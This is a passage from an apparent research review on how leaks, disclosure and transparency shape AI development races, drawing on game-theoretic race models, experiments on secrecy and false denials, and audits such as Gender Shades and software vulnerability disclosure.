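Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four cases from the Cold War and after, two of which concern a large gap. In October 1957 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. By contrast, states such as Argentina and Brazil, which had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons, have stayed out of a race in which everyone can see how far behind they would start.

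The other two concern a small gap. The Soviet Union's launch of the satellite Sputnik, also in October 1957, showed Americans that they had underestimated their rival. President Eisenhower gave new priority to the delayed Vanguard satellite project, and the United States had a satellite in orbit four months later. South Africa kept its nuclear weapons programme secret, finished its first weapon in 1979 and had made five more by 1990. Its rivals did not know how far behind they were and did not race to catch up, although the United States was suspicious enough to stop exporting nuclear fuel to South Africa.

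These cases show that the model can describe real events, but they are poor tests of it. Khrushchev's boast and Sputnik came in the same month and involved the same two states, so it is hard to separate the American responses to them. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented the missile race by backing up its claims. But the Soviet Union was behind, so it could not have backed them up. Honest disclosure might have calmed the United States, but it would have defeated the purpose of the boast.

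Their example of rising decisiveness is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the US government to forecast when it would have a bomb. It then spent heavily and went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The United States had entered the war by then, so greater enmity could also explain the change.

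### A lag before rivals can see

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a race that lasts for years between two firms that watch each other. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to develop, from zero (pausing) to one (racing). Safety research raises a safety threshold at a fixed speed g, which is slower than racing. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits, and this risk can increase as the more advanced firm moves further above the threshold. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

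The firms could stay safe by "pacing", which means advancing together at the speed of the threshold. Whether they will do so depends on what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard, a single number that summarises how dangerous it is to race from the threshold onwards. There are three possibilities:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is worth the risk whatever the rival does, and the firms can't sustain pacing.
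- If it is between that value and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is still an equilibrium but unconditional racing isn't, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. Firms that start level at the threshold each get a payoff of 0.400 if both pace and 0.345 if both race, so both would prefer that they both pace. But a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets only 0.340, compared with 0.345 if it races too. Each may therefore race if it expects the other to.

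This analysis assumes that each firm can see the other's progress immediately. In practice, developers use new models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it, and assume the rival sees the capability only once it is deployed. A firm that stops pacing can then race undetected for a period L and build a lead of (1 − g) × L. The rival starts racing when it finds out, but the first firm keeps its lead.

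The model gives the longest lag at which pacing can last. With the same values of α, β and g, a discount rate of 3, and a risk that is the same at any distance above the threshold, pacing can survive a lag of up to 0.61 if the risk is 0.9, but only 0.09 if the risk is 0.6. One unit of time is how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. The less dangerous racing looks, the sooner each firm has to be able to see what the other is doing. No lag is short enough for pacing to last if the risk is below 0.5, and pacing can survive any lag if the risk is 1 or more.

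Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example by letting an "embedded evaluator" such as METR follow their research from inside. Several laboratory leaders called for slower development in September 2026, and the model supports pairing such a slowdown with outside monitoring. But at every lag there is still an equilibrium in which both firms race, so seeing each other's progress makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

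### Why the models disagree about openness

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness can make a decisive race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh find that it makes restraint easier. The findings differ mainly because of timing. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, each state chooses its safety level once, so it can use what it learns about its rival only to judge whether cutting corners will win the race. It can't make its own caution conditional on its rival's, because it has no later move. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep moving and can punish a rival that speeds up, but only after they notice.

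The models also differ in the prize. Emery-Xu and colleagues' model has a single winner, so tied rivals are strongly tempted to edge ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms earn profits until a disaster happens, and pacing is easiest when they are tied. In the pacing equilibrium, a follower races to catch up, and the leader may pause to let it. Catching up does no harm because the danger depends only on the more advanced firm's position. This assumption fits risks at the frontier of research better than risks from careless releases by companies further behind.

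Emery-Xu and colleagues note that when rivals can make agreements over time, information can help them by letting each base its behaviour on the other's. The effect of openness therefore depends on whether the rivals have an agreement to enforce. Frequent checks help rivals stay below a limit they have agreed on. But if they have no agreement and expect one release to decide the race, publishing two nearly equal scores gives both a reason to take less care over safety.

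An evaluator could serve the first purpose without the second by reporting only whether each developer is within the limit. In all these models, both sides learn about each other under known rules, whereas a leak usually exposes one developer, once, at a time someone else chose. The exposed developer may have learned nothing about its rivals, and the rivals can't be sure of learning anything more.

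### Revealing dangerous capabilities

Researchers who proposed in 2023 that developers test their models for extreme risks also warned about sharing the results with competitors. Rivals could learn about coming product improvements from pre-release results and might rush out their own models with less time for safety work. Tests for dangerous capabilities create a particular problem because a model that is good at hacking, say, is usually good at other things too, so competitors can also infer how advanced the model is. They may conclude that they are falling behind and give up some safety to catch up. The researchers cited Emery-Xu and colleagues' formal model in support.

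One proposal is for developers to share more of their alignment results, which concern whether a model behaves as its developer intends. A developer would promptly tell others about unexpected or important alignment problems but describe the model's training only in outline, unless a whole class of training methods caused the problem. It would report dangerous capabilities only when they passed certain thresholds, set high enough that the reports didn't reveal fine detail, and would wait until deployment to share more.

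The proposal makes sense if the main danger is a close race between developers with no agreement. But if the developers are trying to pace themselves, waiting until deployment to disclose capabilities causes the lag that Fudenberg and Koh want to shorten. Threshold reports partly resolve this conflict, since rivals learn whether a developer's model has passed the threshold but not by how much. If the threshold is high, though, a developer can build a considerable lead before it has to report anything.

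A rival's response also depends on how far behind it is. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models competition between states over risky technologies. In the model, the laggard cuts corners when it is highly adversarial and fairly close to the leader. A less capable or only moderately adversarial laggard doesn't use the risky technology until it has caught up. A leaked capability result is therefore most dangerous when it reaches a hostile rival that is nearly level with the leader, which is also the rival best able to use it.

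### Revealing a safety failure

News that a model failed a safety test can affect rivals in several ways, the simplest of which is deterrence. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), developers share the market in proportion to their speed, but those that ignore safety precautions may be found out, and then nobody adopts their products. Suppose a developer that ignores precautions works three times as fast as a careful rival. It gets three-quarters of the market, compared with half if it is careful too. Leaving aside the possibility of a disaster, ignoring precautions gives it a larger expected share unless the chance of exposure is more than one in three. Leakers and outside testers raise that chance, so a developer that expects them may become more careful before anyone reveals anything.

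A failure can also show that the technology is more dangerous than everyone thought. Fudenberg and Koh prove that a higher hazard makes pacing easier to sustain and universal racing harder. In the earlier calculation, raising the risk from 0.6 to 0.9 increased the longest lag at which firms could sustain pacing from 0.09 to 0.61. This happens only if both firms believe the bad news and accept that it applies to them.

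If rivals instead blame one company's carelessness, they may see an opportunity. Suppose the company that failed was far ahead, and repairing the fault sets it back half a unit of capability. In the decisive race in the table, its lead shrinks from 1.0 to 0.5 and the risk of disaster rises from 4 to 54 per cent. Sharing alignment results can therefore be harmful, because competitors can learn from a bad result that the leader will be late. A discloser that wants all developers to slow down has a better chance if it can show that the fault comes from a method they all use.

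Spreading a remedy can make competitors less cautious. *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes this as "risk compensation", where they respond to a safer technology by using it sooner or more freely. If they had been holding back from the riskiest technologies, this can cancel part of the safety gain or even reverse it.

### Revealing intentions

Rivals can learn what a developer intends to do from a leaked plan, such as a release date or a decision to skip a test. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, this matters most when the effective hazard is in the middle range. Both racing and pacing are then equilibria, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A memo showing that one firm plans to race could end a period of restraint even though no firm's capability has changed, and evidence that it plans to hold back could help start one. When the hazard is low, neither leak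 makes much difference, because each firm does better by racing whatever the other does.

A plan to stop is weaker evidence than an actual stop. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models firms that can stop for good but learn of each other's decision only after a random delay. Each firm also suspects that the other may be a type that never stops. Both firms can stop at a known date, trusting each other to do so, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows when it finds out. Faster detection encourages a firm to stop first, because a willing rival will follow sooner. But a firm also loses less by ignoring the known date and racing until it sees its rival stop, and if both firms do that, neither stops.

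More transparency can therefore make matters worse before it makes them better. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each firm thinks there is only about an 8 per cent chance that the other would ever stop. With an average delay of three units of time, both can still stop at a known date. With a delay of one unit, every equilibrium leads to disaster, but with a delay of half a unit, stopping first becomes worthwhile and restraint is possible again. The example is stylised, but it suggests a modest improvement in monitoring, such as an occasional leak, could weaken an informal understanding without providing enough certainty to replace it.

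Commitments that firms make early may hold up better. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a profit-sharing pledge to the race of Armstrong and colleagues. Every firm promises to give a share of any enormous profits to good causes, which makes losing less bad for a firm and so reduces effective enmity. If firms value those causes as much as their own profits, pledging half the prize cuts enmity by half. If enmity starts at 1, a leader 0.3 ahead would then choose a safety level of 0.6 instead of 0.3.

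Bova and colleagues also find that firms would rarely want to abandon the pledge after learning each other's capabilities, and that firms have the strongest reasons to join when the race is most dangerous. Their model assumes that a court or some other body can make the winner pay, which may be hard if the winner has become extremely powerful. If the pledge can be enforced, developers that sign before anyone's test results come out have less to fear from a later leak, because the pledge gives them less reason to cut safety if they learn they are nearly level.

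## Experiments on belief and on competitors' reactions

Formal models make assumptions about how people reason, for example that buyers take a seller's silence as a sign of bad news, or that rivals work out how much safety a lead allows them to keep. Experimenters have tested some of these assumptions on volunteers, mostly ordinary adults paid small sums to take part. The volunteers judged foreign-policy papers and political scandals, or played simple games, so applying any of the results to a leaked AI test requires a further inference.

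### How people read silence

Unravelling depends on an audience that assumes the worst about whatever a sender withholds. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game between a sender with private information and a receiver who had to act on what the sender revealed. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, so unravelling was incomplete. Many receivers thought too well of senders who stayed silent. Senders' beliefs about what receivers would do were accurate on average and closely related to how much they withheld.

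The five developers who scored 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 on the same safety test show what such receivers are worth to a company with something to hide. Suppose half the customers ignore silence and treat any silent developer as average, at 50. The other half correctly work out the average of the silent group. If the developers with 0 and 25 both hide, customers' average estimate of each is

0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 12.5 = 31,

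so the developer with 25 gains by hiding. If only a fifth of customers ignore silence, the estimate falls to 20 and the developer with 25 does better to publish. The dividing line is one customer in three.

Customers like these also increase the effect of leaks. In Grossman's market, leaking the hidden zero would change nothing, because every buyer has already inferred it. When half the customers ignore silence, the same leak cuts the average estimate of that developer from 31 to 0.

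Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when receivers had no repeated feedback. Customers of AI companies also get little feedback, since they seldom find out what a silent developer was hiding. A run of leaks might teach them to distrust silence, which would give developers with middling results a reason to publish without waiting for a leak. But real leaks come months apart and concern different companies and tests, so customers would learn more slowly than players who repeat one game.

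Readers' tendency to overlook silence can also hurt a developer whose model did well. They won't take a hostile critic's silence as good news, so the developer has to publish the passing results itself. They probably also overlook the nine results missing from a story about one failure. If so, more of them will react like the reader in the ten-test example who put the probability of "unsafe" at 0.80 than like the one who put it at 0.60. The laboratory game did not test how readers react to this kind of partial report.

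### Documents marked secret

A leaked document may persuade people partly because it was secret. Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014), in *The Secrecy Heuristic*, ran three experiments on US foreign policy and found that people treat secrecy as a sign of quality in information. In one, 97 Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, assessed four foreign political candidates. The participants gave secret information more weight than public information.

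Another experiment used two government papers from 1995 about whether the United States should try to stop Belarus selling fighter jets to Peru. According to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, a State Department paper supported intervention and a National Security Council paper opposed it. The researchers told some participants that the first paper had been classified and told others that the second had. In the researchers' account, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Secret Information Is More Trusted*, most people thought that whichever paper they were told had been classified was more accurate and better reasoned. Because each paper was described as classified to some participants, a difference in quality between the papers can't explain the result.

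Writing in The New York Times after the revelations about National Security Agency surveillance, the researchers argued that people overvalue information simply because it is secret. The experiment with the two papers supports this, since it changed only the label on the text. Outside the laboratory, though, the label may be a fair clue to importance, because organisations do take more trouble to hide things that matter. They also hide drafts, gossip and mistakes, and a technology company may mark almost everything confidential, so its label is probably weaker evidence than a government's.

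If the effect carries over, it helps a discloser in an argument with a developer, because the leaked memo was secret and the developer's reply is public. This may mislead readers when the memo records an engineer's first impression of a test and the published report contains the corrected result. The effect would also help forgers and officials who plant stories, because readers react to the "secret" label before they know whether it is accurate.

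Blacking out parts of a document to protect a source may reduce this advantage for the discloser. In two experiments, reading complete documents reduced belief in a conspiracy compared with a control group, but apparent redactions in the same documents weakened that effect. The lack of a stated reason for the redactions did not seem to explain the difference. A developer that answers a leak with a heavily redacted safety report may therefore persuade fewer people than it expects and help critics who allege a cover-up, even if it has good reasons for the redactions.

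Anonymous disclosures can also build support for what they reveal. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) examines "quasi-secrecy", the selective revelation of foreign-policy secrets, for example by officials who won't give their names. Drawing on two survey experiments with nationally representative samples, it argues that such disclosures can increase public support for military force because people infer that the policy will succeed. Similarly, an alarmed employee who anonymously reports that an unreleased model is frighteningly capable might unintentionally convince investors that the company is ahead of its competitors.

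People's opinion of secrecy depends on the reason for it. *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* describes a survey experiment that randomly varied a government's justification for negotiating in private. Respondents generally disliked secrecy, but found it more acceptable when the talks involved sensitive information or when secrecy made an agreement more likely, and less acceptable when the government wanted to avoid criticism at home. A developer that withheld the results of a hacking test can often truthfully say that the details would help criminals. An internal email showing managers worrying about headlines would weaken that defence, and might damage the company more than the test result.

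### When the target calls a true story false

The "liar's dividend" is the benefit that a public figure gains by dismissing a true, damaging story as fake. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, measured it in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. They presented real scandals involving four politicians, in text to 11,820 participants and in video to 3,467. Some participants then saw a statement from the politician claiming that the story was misinformation.

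The statements used two strategies. One was to suggest that nobody can tell what is true any more. The other was to call on supporters to rally against hostile opponents and media. Jim Fouts, an American mayor, had used the second strategy in real life. He dismissed recordings of himself making derogatory remarks about women and Black people as "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed them, and accused his opponents of trying to hijack a ceremony for Martin Luther King Day.

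Both strategies raised support for the politician across party lines when used against text. They worked better than silence or an apology, and at least as well as a plain denial. They mostly failed against video, although the appeal to supporters had some success in one study. In another experiment, fact-checking could remove the gain in support entirely.

It is not clear that the politicians gained by changing what people believed. The effect on belief in the scandal was mixed and depended on how Schiff and colleagues measured it, and trust in the media generally did not fall. Some people may want a reason to go on supporting a politician more than they want to know whether the story is true. A discloser may therefore convince people that a leak is genuine without getting them to penalise the target. The fact-checking result is more encouraging because it suggests that independent confirmation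 can affect support as well as belief.

Most AI test results are text and numbers, and false denials worked against that kind of evidence in the experiments. A screen recording of a model misbehaving seems closer to the video used in the experiments, but it is easier to stage than a film of a well-known politician speaking. AI-generated video has also improved since then, so real footage may now be easier to dismiss. A discloser who expects a denial would do better to have someone independent authenticate the material before publication.

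A company also has more to lose by lying than these politicians had. A regulator can demand the original documents, and a large customer can ask for the full test report before renewing a contract, while voters in a survey can only change their opinion. The experiments measured what the politician gained from the claim but not later losses, such as a lawsuit or a lost contract, so they may overstate what a developer could gain from the same lie, particularly if most of its revenue comes from businesses. The gain is likely to be larger among casual users and enthusiastic fans, who have less reason to check.

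### An experimental race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* studied behaviour rather than belief. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 finished. Each participant ran an imaginary company in a race against one other. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more in that round. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

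Whoever was further ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, and players who tied split it. A winner who had played unsafe risked a setback that wiped out their earnings from the race. The risk was proportional to the share of unsafe rounds, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The loser did not face this risk.

After the first round, people facing a maximum risk of 60 per cent and those facing a maximum of 90 per cent both chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time. The researchers had predicted that the 90 per cent group would be more careful. A group with a 10 per cent maximum chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time, but this comparison is weaker because the group was added later and 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 and 43 per cent in the other two. The gap was no longer statistically significant once the researchers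 adjusted for nationality and other personal differences.

Participants' attitudes to risk didn't predict unsafe choices either. The researchers had measured these beforehand by asking each participant to pick one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed payment to a coin toss between a very small sum and a large one.

The rules may explain why the stated risk mattered so little. Even the smallest lead won the whole prize, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, so a player could gain a lot by taking a small risk. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, a player who always plays safe against a rival who does the same ties and earns 59 points (100 points are worth £2). A player who chooses unsafe development just once against that rival wins outright and earns 110.4 points. Even in the 90 per cent group, one unsafe round in nine carries only a 10 per cent risk of losing everything,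 so this player averages about 99 points.

People responded more to how the race was going. Two analyses estimate how a player who had just played safe reacted to the rival's last move and to falling behind. One is the exploratory analysis behind the main findings. The other, which the researchers had registered in advance to study attitudes to risk, allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout.

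| Change | Exploratory analysis: odds of playing unsafe | Registered analysis: odds of playing unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Rival played unsafe in the last round | × 1.8 (p = 0.002) | × 1.3 (p = 0.057) |
| Player is one step further behind, when both last played safe | × 1.3 (p = 0.048) | × 1.3 (p = 0.064) |

Multiplying the odds by 1.8 raises an even chance of playing unsafe to about 65 per cent, and multiplying them by 1.3 raises it to about 57 per cent. A rival must play unsafe for two rounds against a safe opponent to gain one step, so in the exploratory analysis a single unsafe move mattered more than the progress it brought. In the registered analysis the two effects are about equal, and both narrowly miss statistical significance at the usual 5 per cent level.

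The evidence for an effect of falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the exploratory analysis, the effect appears clearly only after both players have played safe, and only if the analysis also accounts for each player's first choice. Among players who had just played unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, with those further ahead slightly more likely to play unsafe again. When the researchers left out these interactions, a player's position had no significant effect. The researchers also caution that the figures are associations, because each choice depends on the whole history of the race.

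Both players could see each other's moves, progress and accumulated risk throughout, so the experiment can't show what happens when someone suddenly reveals a rival's hidden progress. But it suggests that a rival's conduct deserves as much attention as how far ahead it is. Emery-Xu and colleagues' model concerns revealed capabilities, whereas a whistleblower is more likely to reveal conduct, such as a skipped safety test. If developers behave at all like these players, publicising a skipped test could lead competitors to skip tests too.

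The game had no regulators or customers to punish an unsafe company. In a real market, competitors who read about the skipped test would also see what happened to the company as a result. Severe punishment should deter them. The worst result for the discloser is that nothing happens to the company, because competitors then learn that skipping tests is both common and safe for business.

Players were also more likely to switch to safe development after a rival had played safe, so imitation can favour caution too. This is some evidence for the conditional restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing. The experimenters suggest transparency, monitoring and credible commitments to relieve the pressure to match a rival's risks, but they have not yet tested any of these.

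### Role-playing an AI race

Simulation games allow more kinds of interaction than the experimental race, in which two strangers chose between two buttons. Players representing governments and companies can negotiate with, spy on and threaten each other. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game in which players represent the United States, China and AI developers such as Microsoft and Baidu. The sessions ran from September 2020 to July 2024 and took almost 200 hours. An independent specialist then questioned the three lead facilitators about what they had seen.

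In the games, the technology companies generally ended up racing each other. They stressed safety when they talked to governments but often gave it low priority internally, a gap that an insider could expose. Governments were usually slow and reacted to events instead of anticipating them, so officials badly needed the kind of early warning that someone inside a company could have given.

Players also learned about each other through espionage, which was widespread. Theft of trained models or the secrets behind them was among the most common events in the games. Unlike a public discloser, a thief can use what it learns without telling anyone, and the victim may not know that it has lost its lead. Developers that fear theft already have to assume that their strongest rivals know more than the public does. A newspaper story about these developers may therefore reveal a great deal to most readers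 but little to the other side's intelligence service.

Players often split into national blocs, and in some games the losing side used military force to stop the winner from deploying its most powerful system. In the smaller models of a race, a laggard can only work faster or take more risks. If a military response is realistic, evidence that one country is about to win could be far more dangerous than evidence that one company is ahead of another. Players also found it hard to trust agreements to slow down, and deception was common even after they had signed one, so outside verification would have been useful.

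These observations are suggestive, but they come from the memories of people who ran the games and had helped to develop them, and the games had no control group. The design also makes a race likely because it puts players in race-like conditions, and one of its purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. Players who know this may escalate because they think they are expected to. The forty-three sessions show that certain patterns recur within the game, but not how often they would occur outside it or whether a revelation caused any of them.

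### From volunteers to a company's decision

An evaluator who finds that a developer skipped a safety test might have to decide whether to publish. The laboratory game gives her some reason to think that the public has not already guessed. The experiments on denial suggest that a written report alone will leave the company room to say she is wrong, so she should have independent confirmation ready. Neither finding shows whether the company will run the test after she publishes.

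The experiments support the idea that a denial can win some people back, but they don't show whether a report would still change the company's behaviour. That depends on how many customers the denial wins back, how much business is at risk and how much a delay would cost. Suppose, using invented numbers, that customers spend $400 million a year with the developer, and that her report would drive away a fifth of that business unless the company postponed its release to run the test. Postponing would cost $60 million. If customers believe the report, the company stands to lose $80 million by releasing on time, so it should postpone. If a false denial wins back half of the departing customers, it stands to lose only $40 million and should release on time. The report changes many people's minds in both cases, but it changes the company's behaviour only in the first.

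The people whose reactions matter most to the evaluator may not respond as survey participants do. Officials who regularly handle classified papers might be less impressed by a "secret" label, or they might have learned to trust it more. A regulator can question the evaluator for hours, while a survey participant only reads a short text. Chief executives answer to lawyers, boards and investors, and have far more at stake than a £2 prize. Volunteers might take more risks than executives because they have little to lose, or fewer because they have little to gain.

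Companies can also respond in ways that most of these experiments don't allow, such as investigating their staff, cutting off the evaluator's access, quietly dropping the plan or no longer writing things down. Fehrler, of the University of Bremen, studied one such response using a model and an experiment on how members of nominally secret committees share information and vote when any of them might leak what the others have said. A company's safety board is in much the same position. If its members speak less openly because they fear a leak, an evaluator's disclosure could make the company's later decisions worse.

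Researchers could fill some of the gaps fairly cheaply by adapting existing experiments. Myrick, in *Why So Secretive?*, kept the circumstances and outcome of a conflict the same and varied only whether the US government had kept foreign involvement secret from the American public. Researchers could do the same with an AI test result, varying only whether the developer published it, an evaluator reported it or an employee leaked it. They would need to make only one change to the racing game, hiding each player's progress at the start and revealing it halfway through to a random half of the pairs. A third group could learn only that their rival had played unsafe, which would separate the effect of exposing a competitor's lead from that of exposing its conduct.

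## Statistical studies of firms and states after exposure

Researchers have studied how real companies and governments behave after someone publishes their failures, which experiments on laboratory volunteers can't show. These studies compare exposed companies or governments with others, or with themselves before the exposure. The study closest to AI developers concerns face analysis, an older kind of AI that guesses a person's gender or age from a photograph.

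### The Gender Shades audit

In May 2017 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products on photographs of members of parliament. The products were IBM's, Microsoft's and Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii. Of the people photographed, nearly half were women and nearly half had darker skin. In other widely used collections, as few as 5 per cent had darker skin, so a product could score well overall even if it often misjudged darker-skinned women. The auditors used the products as any paying customer could and needed no help from the companies.

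On 19 December 2017, the researchers sent the three companies the paper with the company names removed, and told them when it would become public. The New York Times reported the results, with names, on 9 February 2018.

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. Their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not covered. Amazon's product misjudged 31.37 per cent of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misjudged 22.50 per cent, while neither misjudged any lighter-skinned men. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between each product's highest and lowest group error rates.

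| Company | Named in the audit? | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Kairos | No | No figure | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | No figure | 31.4 |

The named companies improved, but the two missing figures make it hard to say how much of the improvement came from naming them. If Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women had been 45 per cent in 2017, it would have fallen by almost 14 points without anyone naming the company, and the audit could explain only 4 to 17 points of the named companies' improvement. If Amazon's rate had not changed, the audit could explain all of their improvement.

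The researchers did not choose the companies at random either. They picked the original three partly for their market share, Amazon because it was promoting its software to the police, and Kairos because it had publicly discussed the audit. Kairos therefore knew about the problem too, so the comparison may understate the effect of naming. With three companies named in the original audit and two not, a single unusual company could also change the result.

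Other evidence does connect the changes to the audit. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the audit when they announced their new versions. Nobody outside the research team had the photographs before the second test, so the companies could not have trained their products on them.

Fixing the faults the audit exposed was also in the companies' interest. Reducing errors on darker-skinned women lowered each product's overall error rate by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, which gave the companies better products to sell. Because the audit named three competitors together, each also had reason to worry that the others would fix the problem first. An AI developer that learns of an embarrassing fault in its model may respond in the same way. But a developer under pressure to postpone a release has much more to lose, and its competitors gain if it complies.

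The companies and the auditors did not always agree on how much the products had improved. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46 per cent for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97 per cent. IBM had counted only the answers its product gave with at least 99 per cent confidence. Both figures could be accurate, but a customer who used every answer would see an error rate closer to the higher one.

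### Fixing the fault that the audit measured

*Actionable Auditing* soon added Amazon to the named companies by publishing its results. Amazon released a new version of its software, which *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested in October 2019 on photographs of 80 celebrities. The gap in gender classification accuracy between the best and worst groups was now 0.5 percentage points for Amazon and 0.25 for Microsoft, compared with 19.1 for Clarifai, which no one had publicly audited on this task.

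Amazon's change is useful evidence because it came after Amazon moved from the unnamed group to the named one. The fall from 31.4 points to 0.5 probably exaggerates the improvement, since celebrity portraits may be easier to judge than pictures of politicians. But Clarifai's result suggests that the celebrity portraits were not easy for every product.

The same companies did much worse at guessing age. Microsoft and Amazon were both about 29 points less accurate for darker-skinned women than for their best group, even though any guess within eight years of the person's real age counted as correct. Raji and colleagues suggest that public audits may encourage companies to fix only the tasks that auditors test.

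Their own figures partly support that suggestion. Age is harder to judge than gender for every group, and nobody had measured the age gap before the earlier audits. Those audits also left out finding a face in a picture and recognising a celebrity, yet the gaps at Microsoft and Amazon on these two tasks ranged from 0.75 to 6.7 points, so companies don't neglect everything that auditors leave out. Even so, anyone who took the gender results as proof that these products treated all groups alike would have been badly wrong about age.

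A leaked evaluation of a language model could have a similarly narrow effect. If the leak shows that the model helps with one type of cyberattack, its developer can train it to refuse those requests but not related ones. Raji and colleagues recommend examining how companies build and test their products as well as what the products do. They cite studies from Australia and Malaysia in which companies paid more of their taxes after auditors began examining their procedures as well as their accounts.

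Other AI products have changed after public criticism, but these cases usually lack a comparison group. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) gives the example of Twitter, which acknowledged a problem with its picture-cropping algorithm and stopped using it for most previews. The paper also notes that companies carry out most AI audits internally, so outsiders don't always hear of them. The public cases may therefore be a poor guide to how often audits lead to changes.

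### Deadlines for software flaws

The Gender Shades auditors took their timetable from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw in a program often tell its maker privately, allow time for a repair (a patch), and then publish the flaw. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) measured whether publication makes software makers release patches faster. They used records from SecurityFocus, a security information service, and CERT, a centre that coordinates responses to software flaws.

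"An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior" found that disclosing a software flaw made its maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment, if it had not already done so. A second data set gave consistent results. As an illustration, suppose a maker has a 2 per cent chance of releasing a patch on any day while the flaw is secret. Half of such patches would be out after about 34 days. If disclosure raises the daily chance to 5 per cent, half would be out after about 14 days.

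Makers also patched severe flaws faster, and they were slower to patch flaws that CERT had not disclosed. CERT's disclosures may have had more effect because customers and journalists pay more attention to an established institution. CERT may also handle the more important flaws, though Arora and colleagues also had information on severity. If it does matter who discloses a flaw, an AI developer may repair a fault sooner when a recognised testing body reports it than when an anonymous account does.

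Publishing a flaw also tells criminals about it. Some people still favour full and immediate disclosure, whether or not a patch exists. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) describe this position as one side of a long dispute.

Unlike a threat to publish, a deadline doesn't depend on a promise of silence that the target may not believe, because the target knows that the researcher will publish whether or not it acts. Suppose publication would cost a software maker $100 million if customers had no protection, but $10 million if a patch was ready. If the patch costs $30 million, the maker saves $60 million by preparing it.

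This works for AI test results when the developer can repair the fault in time. It works less well for a leaked plan, or for a dangerous capability that the developer can't remove without making the model less useful. The developer may have no equivalent of a patch in those cases, and its easiest response may be to dispute the finding.

### Short sellers and the price of being wrong

While computer-security researchers usually want the flaw repaired, short sellers want the target to lose value. They borrow a company's shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. Some then publish a report accusing the company of fraud or of hiding its problems, and they profit only if investors believe it.

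In *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?*, Ljungqvist and Qian (2016) studied 124 campaigns in which short sellers published reports on companies in the United States between 2006 and 2011. After the reports, investors looked up the companies' filings more often, and shareholders sold. The companies lost $14.8 billion in market value, or about $119 million per campaign. The short sellers were small investors who needed other people to sell, so most of the fall must have come from other investors changing their beliefs about the companies.

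*Active Short Selling by Hedge Funds* found that the shares of companies targeted in hedge funds' campaigns fell by about 7 per cent beyond what market movements would explain. Specific allegations accounted for the effect, rather than general claims that a company was overvalued. A discloser who can name the test that a developer skipped should therefore have more influence than one who says that its safety culture is poor.

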